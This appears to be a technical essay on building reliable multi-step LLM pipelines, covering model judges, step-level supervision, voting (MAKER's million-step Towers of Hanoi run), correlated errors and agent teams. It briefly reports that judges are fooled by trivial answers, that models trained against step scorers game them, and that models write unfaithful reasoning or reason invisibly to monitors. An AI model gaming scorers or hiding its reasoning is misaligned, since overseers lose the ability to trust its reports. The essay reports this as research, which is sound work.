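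A model judge's accuracy depends on which model it checks and how hard the problems are, so its average accuracy can be misleading. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, one validator caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. The validator also rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter, where a company would most want a reliable check.

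Judges are also easy to fool. When an answer was only a single symbol or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:", Llama-3-70B approved it 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better, but a payment system should not depend on that, because whoever writes the invoice also writes much of what the judge reads.

Adding more model judges helps less than you would expect from their number, because nine leading models together gave only about as much information as two independent judges. The invoice company should use model judges only for questions that records and arithmetic can't settle, such as whether "cleaning supplies, March" describes the detergent on the order.

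### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision scores only the final answer. A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, or a wrong one because of a single bad step in an otherwise sound argument, so the final answer alone doesn't show which steps were correct.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used school maths problems to compare scoring each step with scoring only the final answer. Both methods led to similar numbers of right answers, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning when only the final answer was scored. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one scoring model on people's judgements of individual steps and another on final answers. The step-level model was better at picking correct solutions to harder problems. The team also released its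 step labels as a dataset called PRM800K, which became a standard resource for training step-level scoring models.

Outcome supervision has nevertheless become the main method for training reasoning models. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now learn from automatic checks of final answers or of programs' behaviour, which need no human labels for individual steps. Step-level scorers have also proved unreliable when models train against them. When one model learned from such a scorer, 43% of its apparent improvement disappeared when its answers were rephrased, so it had partly learned to write in a style the scorer rated highly. In another such experiment, a small model's score on school maths fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Step labels can also be flawed, and wrong reference answers affect about 20% of those in PRM800K.

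These failures arose in training, where a model has thousands of chances to find a scorer's weaknesses. A loop with two or three retries gives it far fewer, so a step-level validator may still be useful. But the validator is also a model judge, so a developer should measure the errors it misses in the same way.

Checking a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning actually leads to the answer. A model may reach its answer in some other way and then write a plausible justification. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question reduces this problem. It compared chain of thought with "factored decomposition", in which the model writes sub-questions, answers each in a separate context, and then uses the collected answers to settle the original question. For example,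 one sub-question for whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch was "How big is an average Great Dane?" An intermediate method uses the same sub-questions but keeps everything in one context.

| Method | Accuracy | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | Effect of inserting mistakes | Change in accuracy when the prompt is biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
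| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

The two middle columns measure how much the final answer changes when someone alters the model's written reasoning, so higher figures mean that the answer depends more on that reasoning. The last column covers prompts that push the model towards a particular answer, for example with a suggestion from the user. Separate contexts did best on all three measures, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower. Answering sub-questions in one context was more prone to bias than plain chain of thought. Separate contexts help because a call that receives only the question about Great Danes does not include the user's suggestion.

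The experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model from the time of Claude 1.3, so the exact trade-off has probably changed. The gain in faithfulness still helps a validator, because an error it finds in the written steps is more likely to affect the answer. However, an error it misses is also more likely to affect the answer.

A check on written reasoning covers only what the model writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

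### Checks that overlap

Several checks on different parts of a job can together locate an error that none of them could find alone. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses this with methods from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a damaged message. The paper represents a job as a network of small claims, each right or wrong, and checks that each cover a few claims.

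In one example, a four-step proof contains a mistake in step 3. Checkers for the individual steps confirm steps 1 and 2 but are inconclusive on steps 3 and 4. A group check of steps 1 and 4 passes, which confirms step 4. A group check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are already confirmed, the mistake must be in step 3. A passed check is therefore more informative than a failed one, because it confirms every step it covers, whereas a failed check identifies the faulty step only if the others are known to be good.

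The system can fail to find the mistake in three ways, and each needs a different repair. If the group check times out, the developer needs another check that covers step 3. If step 2 is also unconfirmed, the failed check doesn't show which of the two steps is wrong, so the developer needs checks that group the steps differently. If the check finds the mistake but the next call can't read its verdict, the developer needs to fix the hand-off. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that no single error rate can represent all three failures, so a better validator won't make up for a hand-off that loses its verdicts.

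The invoice system checks the total against both the sum of the lines and the purchase order. If the total matches the order but not the sum, the mistake is probably in one of the lines, and the system needs to reread only the lines.

The theory assumes that validators sometimes give no verdict but never confirm something false. The invoice for 20,000 kroner violates that assumption, because a payment in the wrong currency still matches the sum of the invoice's lines and the purchase order, and stays within the spending cap. A fourth comparison of the same number would pass as well. Looking up which currency this supplier normally bills in would catch the error, because it uses a fact that the other checks don't.

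## Repeating a subtask and voting on the answer

A validator checks a result against something else, such as a record, a rule or a test. When a subtask has none of these, a system can run it several times and compare the answers. If three calls read the same account number and one returns a different answer from the other two, at least one call has misread it. The answer that two calls share is probably right, as long as misreadings are rare and different calls seldom make the same one.

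*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this idea. MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab, completed more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. It gives each model call a single step and repeats the step until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. It discards overlong or badly formatted replies before counting.

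### Voting until one answer leads

MAKER stops sampling answers to a step as soon as one answer is *k* votes ahead of each of the others. A fixed nine-vote rule would make nine calls on every step, including the obvious ones. With *k* at 3, three matching replies are enough. If one of the early replies is wrong, the right answer needs four votes.

To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose that each reply is right with probability *p* and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. This is the hardest case, because wrong votes that scatter are easier to beat. Take a sequence that ends with the right answer three votes ahead, such as right, wrong, right, right, right. Its probability is *p*⁴(1 − *p*). If every vote flips, the wrong answer wins instead, with probability (1 − *p*)⁴*p*. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence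 has a mirror image like this, and the ratio is always the same, because the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to one, which gives:

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If a single call gets a step right 90% of the time, the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1, and requiring a lead of three votes raises them to 729 to 1. Voting lowers accuracy when a single call is right less than half the time. At 40%, for example, accuracy falls to 23% with a lead of three votes and to 4% with a lead of eight.

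For a task of *s* steps, all of which must be right, the product rule gives:

P(whole task correct) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The least *k* that reaches a target *t* follows by rearranging. The term ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ must be no larger than *t*^(−1/*s*) − 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is negative when *p* is above one half, gives:

*k* ≥ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

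The system rounds the result up to a whole number. If each of the six invoice subtasks counts as one step with a 5% error rate, a lead of two votes raises the chance that all six succeed from 73.5% to 98.4%. A lead of three raises it to 99.9% and takes about 20 calls instead of six. These figures assume that errors are independent.

MAKER's task has 1,048,575 steps. To have a 95% chance of finishing without a mistake, a system can make at most about one error per 20 million steps on average.

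| Per-step success rate | Least *k* | Average votes per step | Whole task succeeds | Whole task succeeds with *k* one lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 3 | 3.0 | 99.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 97.6% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 95.9% | 94% |

A model that gets one step in ten wrong could still finish the task, but it would need a little over three times as many votes as one that gets one in 500 wrong. A model that is right only 60% of the time would need 210 votes per step. As the last column shows, a lead that is one vote too small can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure, so a developer should measure *p* before choosing *k*.

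### What larger subtasks cost

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. The total number of votes for the task is that number times the number of steps.

The required lead, *k*, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*. At *p* = 0.99, each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, which allows a task about 99 times as long. A task of 1,023 steps needs a lead of three, and one of 1,048,575 steps needs a lead of four. The second task is 1,025 times as long and costs about 1,370 times as much.

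Cost grows much faster with the number of steps in each call. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match at every step. When *p* is 0.99, a ten-step reply is entirely right 90% of the time, but a thousand-step reply is entirely right only about once in 23,000 attempts. The wrong replies go wrong in different places, so they rarely match each other. Meyerson and colleagues derive a cost proportional to *k*/*p*ᵐ⁻¹, where *m* is the number of steps per call, so cost grows exponentially with *m*. With *p* still at 0.99, ten steps per call cost 9% more than one, a hundred cost twice as much, and a thousand cost about 17,000 times as much.

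The derivation favours larger subtasks because it assumes that the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, which differs from it in a single step. A call that covers a hundred steps can go wrong at any of them, so there are at least a hundred such wrong answers, and any of them could win the vote. At *p* = 0.998, the assumption makes calls of a hundred steps appear 19% cheaper than calls of one step, because the formula then requires a lead of only two votes. Counting all hundred wrong answers raises the required lead back to three and removes the saving.

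The formula also assumes that a longer call is as accurate at each step as a short one, although accuracy tends to fall as a run goes on. This understates the cost of long calls. The formula understates the cost of short calls too, because it assumes a fixed cost per step and leaves out the instructions that every separate call has to repeat. Grouping a handful of reliable steps into one call therefore adds little cost. The exponential penalty becomes serious when a single call is more likely than not to contain an error.

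### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Models that write out the whole solution in one go solve far fewer puzzles as the number of disks rises. *Lost in Context* (2026) tested five models, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 96% of puzzles with six disks, 55% with eight and 2% with twelve. If errors came at a constant rate, the eight-disk result would mean about one wrong move in 430. The strongest current models would probably solve larger puzzles, but a twenty-disk puzzle takes more than a million moves.

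In each call, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which became the input to the next step.

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of steps. Small models without long reasoning did about as well as more expensive reasoning models, and error rates stayed stable as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, which they expected to cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models.

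With *k* at 3 and a limit of 750 tokens per reply, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Almost all the cost came from the first three rounds of sampling, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to receive three votes would also have produced the correct moves.

Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk underneath the smallest one as free to move, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeated its reasoning until it hit the token limit. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to cluster on the same steps.

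Meyerson and colleagues measured this clustering by counting the steps whose first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the program accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding malformed replies removed some of these steps, apparently because a model that gets the format wrong often gets the puzzle wrong too. If a share *v* of replies is kept, the cost rises by a factor of 1/*v*, so discarding bad replies adds little to the cost when they are rare.

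Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model took the first disk listed as the top one and made an illegal move with disk 13. These replies wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted them as two wrong answers. This split probably helped the right answer, because it had to lead each wrong answer by three votes rather than their combined total. A validator that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected both.

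### Objections to the experiment

Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER the strategy so that they could test its ability to carry out instructions separately from its ability to think of a plan. In a smaller experiment, they had the system plan as well. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. As the number of votes increased, the system reached a perfect score on five-digit by five-digit multiplication and 95% on six-digit by six-digit. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because in arithmetic a good way to split a problem is usually easy to recognise.

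The steps were also unusually uniform, which suits a formula with a single value of *p*. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason. One abnormal step can ruin a long run, and if its success rate is below one half, more votes make failure more likely. They suggest rewording the prompt between attempts so that the same phrasing doesn't keep causing the same error. In the invoice system, matching an order is much harder than copying a date, so a developer would need to estimate *p* and choose *k* separately for each subtask.

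A third objection is that a short program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how far a language model's execution can scale, and the puzzle suits that purpose. But the features that make the puzzle easy to program also make its steps easy to vote on. The current position contains everything a call needs, and each step has one right answer, which every correct reply writes the same way. In a task such as replying to a supplier, two good answers will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but the vote would then depend on that model's judgment, which can be wrong.

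No run of comparable length on ordinary work seems to exist yet. *LEAD* (2026) also uses puzzles and supplies the best strategy in the prompt. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code, through 196 dependent calls. A "driver" carried four large numbers from call to call, and "workers" did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three samples for each operation. Both roles used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

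Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors. When a run still failed, the cause was nearly always the driver passing on a wrong number, and correcting all the arithmetic did not fix those runs. The voting did not cover the driver's own work, whereas MAKER's votes covered both the move and the position that the next call received. The invoice system could have the same problem if three calls voted on an amount and a fourth copied it into the hand-off unchecked.

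In seven of Pai and Xian's long runs, the driver skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, from 40 to 47. If several voters tend to skip the same rounds, the winning answer may well omit them too.

### When voters share a mistake

In the 1970s and 1980s, designers of safety-critical software hoped to gain reliability in a similar way. Separate teams would write the same program from one specification, and the system would run all the versions and take a vote. The gain depended on the teams making different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

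Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the rest was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. A later study of the faults found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so different reasoning did not guarantee independent failures.

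At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one case, so a majority of all 27 would have been right every time, though a panel of three could still have contained two that failed together. Correlation is most damaging when a shared cause makes most of the voters wrong. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that, as voters are added, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are any such cases, adding voters can't bring the error rate to zero, and a small panel may do slightly better than a very large one. The proof assumes that voters' errors are independent once the shared circumstances are fixed.

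Suppose 3% of invoices are smudged scans. Each call has an 80% chance of misreading the account number on a smudged invoice, always in the same way, and a 2% chance on any other invoice. A single call is wrong on 4.3% of all invoices, and a majority vote of three calls is wrong on 2.8%. With a very large number of calls, the error rate rises to 3.0%, because the vote is wrong on every smudged invoice and right on every other one. With only three calls, the correct reading sometimes wins on a smudged invoice by chance.

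Aksu also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated panel is worth. Let *γ* be the correlation between any two voters, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. For *n* voters:

effective number of voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes. This variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when voters are independent, but part of it remains at any panel size when they are correlated. The effective number of voters is the size of the independent panel with the same variance. At *γ* = 0.1, three voters are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, ten to 5.3, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. The limit is 1/*γ*, which is ten here. In the example with smudged scans, *γ* is about 0.43, so no panel is equivalent to more than 2.3 independent voters.

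The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, but it does not determine the error rate by itself. Errors would still be correlated if the smudged scans only lowered each call's accuracy to 70%, yet a large enough panel would get every invoice right. A developer therefore also needs a sample with known answers to find the cases where most attempts agree on a wrong answer.

### Committees of language models

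*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured shared errors in 174,384 votes by 28 models. Each model accepted or rejected items in four tasks with known answers: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions.

Repeated votes by the same model were highly correlated, with a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority of three such votes did hardly better than one. Votes by open-weight models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. These correlations are for an underlying score that Li and Hai infer from the votes, so they cannot replace *γ* in the formula for effective voters. Li and Hai's own formula gives the error rate of an infinitely large panel. For models that are right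 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, that rate is about 14%, so unlimited voting would remove less than a third of the errors.

Using models from different developers may not be enough to make their errors independent. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families did. A developer should compare candidate models on the same known cases and choose those that fail on different ones.

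These results look very different from MAKER's. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step had an error in both runs. This is probably because the puzzle errors were mostly random slips in a task the model could do, whereas a misconception will usually produce the same wrong answer again. Each run also had too few errors for the comparison to reveal the handful of persistently difficult steps that appeared later among the million steps.

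*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies of a model, and found the same limit. As a team grows, its vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. On school maths, a single call was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five was right 34.1% of the time. In a team of 30, at least one call was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting could not identify which one.

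Averaging a model's numerical estimates also helped little. On questions that ask for a rough figure, such as the size of a population, about 87% of the squared error was common to all of a model's attempts, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A mixed team of five models was more accurate than any of its members on these questions. On tasks with exact answers, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member, so a company that can identify its best model may gain nothing by adding weaker ones.

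Fortuna and Bertalanič asked most of the models to answer before explaining, so the answers could not be affected by the slips in written reasoning that voting is good at removing. Voting helps more when the model reasons before each answer. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vote over several chains of thought raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.6% to 53.2%. This gain is far smaller than the independent-vote formula would suggest.

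A company can choose how many votes a decision needs, even when the voters' errors are correlated. A majority vote gives both kinds of error equal weight, although paying a fraudster usually costs much more than holding a genuine invoice. When Li and Hai set the threshold according to the loss from each kind of error, the average loss on new items fell by 13% compared with a majority vote. Also accounting for correlation brought the total reduction to 16%, so most of the benefit came from weighing the losses, which needs no model of shared errors. For a new bank account, the invoice system could require a unanimous vote and otherwise send the case to a clerk. Unanimous approval can still be wrong, because errors on bad cases can be more correlated than errors on good ones, and a convincing forgery may fool every voter.

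### Comparing the reasons instead of counting votes

Instead of voting, a system can find where the attempts diverge and judge only those points. AgentAuditor, built by Yang and colleagues, breaks each attempt's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the attempts form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, another model compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained this model on examples in which the most popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply choose the most popular one.

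Across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks, auditing was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. A model that judged the complete attempts did about as well as the vote and used 81% more tokens than the auditor. The results on individual problems show where the gain came from:

| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, only a minority right | Competition maths, majority right | Competition maths, only a minority right |
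|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The auditor sometimes overturns a correct majority, so auditing helps only if the minority is right often enough. Based on the school maths figures, it improves results overall if the minority is right at least once for every 24 times the majority is right. On competition maths, the minority must be right about once for every ten. Auditing helps stronger models less. On school maths, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It cannot help when every attempt makes the same mistake.

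In long tasks where agents use tools, the evidence can come from outside the models. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instructs the model that merges several runs to trust what the tools returned over what the agents concluded from it. One run with a clear observation should outweigh many that reached another answer by reasoning alone. If two calls in the invoice system return "probably matches" for an order, but a third looks up the order and finds it already paid, the system should use the third answer.

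Repeating a subtask helps less when every attempt reads the same input. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik consider MAKER structurally similar to their networks of overlapping checks, but note that MAKER's votes are random repetitions. If an account number is smudged on a scan, for example, comparing it once with the supplier file helps more than rereading the scan.

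## When splitting beats a single agent, and when it loses

Checks, votes and hand-offs require extra model calls, and a developer could instead spend the same money on letting one agent work for longer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues aimed to give each one the same amount of computation.

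### Five designs on six benchmarks

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task in one context |
| Independent | Three agents work without communicating, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | A coordinator divides the task among three agents, checks their results and can start further rounds, up to five in all |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate the task over three rounds and settle on an answer |
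| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, which can also send each other a few messages |

These results are only indirect evidence about systems like the invoice system, because they come from teams of agents, and a team doesn't necessarily divide its task. In the independent and decentralised designs, the agents work side by side on the same task. Only the designs with a coordinator divide it into subtasks. The invoice system divides its task without using a team, because fixed code passes the work from one call to the next.

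The next table shows average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
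| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

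Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In a team, a coordinator told one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall. The lookup took one action and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent did anything useful. In the financial questions, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, and covered neither well. A team could research news, filings and business operations in parallel before the coordinator combined the findings.

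However, three agents that never communicated improved the score on the financial questions by 57%, about 70% of the centralised team's improvement, so the coordinator doesn't explain most of the gain. Their score may have improved because the benchmark grades answers against a list of points that experts expect, and three answers joined together may cover more of those points than one.

Processing an invoice is more like PlanCraft, because most of the subtasks depend on the one before. A team of agents discussing each invoice would probably do worse than one agent. The company can still process hundreds of invoices in parallel with one agent per invoice, since invoices rarely depend on each other and the agents wouldn't need to communicate.

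### When a single agent already does well

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to lose when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 configurations. Let *b* be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Leaving aside a smaller term for duplicated work, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to:

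0.040 − 0.236*b*

This is zero when *b* is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The exact figure is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

This ceiling, which they call their most robust result, does not pass both of their stricter statistical tests. The term for the ceiling, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis, meaning that a result this strong would be rare if there were no effect. The p-value rises to 0.105 after adjusting for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The term that does pass both tests shows that, as expected, success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well.

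The results for individual models support the ceiling more clearly. Kim and colleagues list scores for nine models on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, giving 18 comparisons. In all nine cases where the single agent scored at least 45%, the four team designs scored lower on average. In the other nine, the teams did better in six and worse in three, with all three losses on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 25–35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 30–55%. Chance probably exaggerates the pattern, because each score comes from only 20 tasks and a single agent with a lucky set of runs is harder to beat.

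A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged 34%, about the same as on the financial questions, yet the best team gained almost nothing. On WorkBench, single agents averaged 63%, and the decentralised team still improved on that slightly. The structure of the task therefore matters as well as the room for improvement, but six benchmarks are too few to separate their effects reliably.

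The ceiling implies that teams should help less as models improve, at least on a fixed set of tasks. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. This comparison favours the teams a little, because each model's best team was chosen from four after the results were known. Even so, newer models can clearly still benefit from teams on tasks they find hard. All three models are about a year old, and the strongest current models may well be above the ceiling on tasks like these.

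### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the coordinator, which can catch an agent's mistake before it reaches the final answer.

The 17.2 figure for independent teams is a "trace-level" estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the run records. It does not mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time across the six benchmarks, so even a team that failed every time would have only 1.87 times their error rate.

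Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure:

task-level amplification = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

A single agent failed 53.4% of the time. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or about 18% more often, while centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent, at 53.7%.

The trace-level figure also did little to predict success, with no significant effect by itself once the fitted equation included the other measures. Each design has a single value for all six benchmarks, so the analysis can't fully separate amplification from other differences between the designs.

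The types of error that Kim and colleagues recorded are better evidence for a central check. Agents failed to use a fact they had already established at a rate of 15.8–25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. Adding messages between agents introduced other failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

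The independent design is also weaker than most real systems without a coordinator because it has no voting step. A developer who uses several calls to read the same account number would at least compare the answers.

### Choosing a design in advance

The fitted equation is meant to help developers choose a design before they build it. In cross-validation, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). Yet it identified the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice.

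Both figures can be true because choosing a design only requires ranking the options correctly. If the equation predicts 60% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the real figures are 35% and 20%, it still picks the better design even though both predictions are far off. The ranking is also easy to predict on some benchmarks, such as PlanCraft, where the single agent beat every team design on average.

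The 87% applies only to new configurations on the same six benchmarks. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google summary of an earlier version with 180 configurations, overstates it as the success rate on "unseen tasks". When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its success rates poorly. It also wrongly selected the hybrid design for all three of the newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 39%, below the single agent's 45%.

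Most of the equation's accuracy comes from the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. A version that used only these reached an R² of 0.360, so measuring overhead, redundancy and error amplification added very little. The full equation also needs the single agent's success rate on the task. A company has to build and test the single agent to get that number, and by then it could test a team on the same sample instead of using the equation.

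If a company uses a team, the stronger model should probably do the work rather than coordinate it. In three pairs of centralised teams, one pair for each developer, scores were 2 to 5 percentage points higher when the stronger model did the work and the weaker one coordinated than when the roles were reversed. This agrees with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues on planners and workers. A team made up entirely of the stronger model still did better than any of these mixed teams.

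### Comparisons with equal computation

A fixed token budget puts teams at a disadvantage. If three agents share one agent's budget, each gets a third of the tokens and uses some of them on messages instead of reasoning. A company that cares more about accuracy than cost could pay for more tokens, so a loss under a fixed budget doesn't show that teams are useless. But the company should also test what a single agent could do with the larger budget.

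Kim and colleagues probably matched token budgets less closely than they intended. They report the same average number of reasoning tokens for every design, but centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task, while single agents took 7.2. The two had almost the same success rate, but single agents solved about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. A stricter match would probably have made the teams look worse.

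Many studies compare a team of agents with a single answer from one model, which gives the team an advantage from its extra attempts even if the agents' messages are worthless. *PACE* examined this problem across nine published studies, including part of Kim and colleagues' data. In one of the nine, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, 74.7%. The debate beat single answers by 4.5 points but did about 3 points worse than the vote, which used less compute.

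Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer led when compared with several independent attempts. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated attempts or a matched budget, and did not beat them in 74% of those comparisons. When the budget was explicitly matched, the average gap was only 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of earlier claims, so these averages probably make teams look worse than the wider literature would.

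*PACE* also gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate. Let *K* be the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds, and *r* the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If each agent reads the others' latest messages from the second round on:

equivalent answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

The first term counts each agent's answer in each round, and the second counts the messages the agents read. With five agents, three rounds and *r* at 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as 35 independent answers, more than twice the 15 the agents write.

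*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* controlled the budget more directly. It gave one agent and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best design or statistically tied with the best. The budgets were imperfectly matched for the Gemini models, because a single call often stopped well short of its budget while several calls together produced more visible reasoning, which would have favoured the teams.

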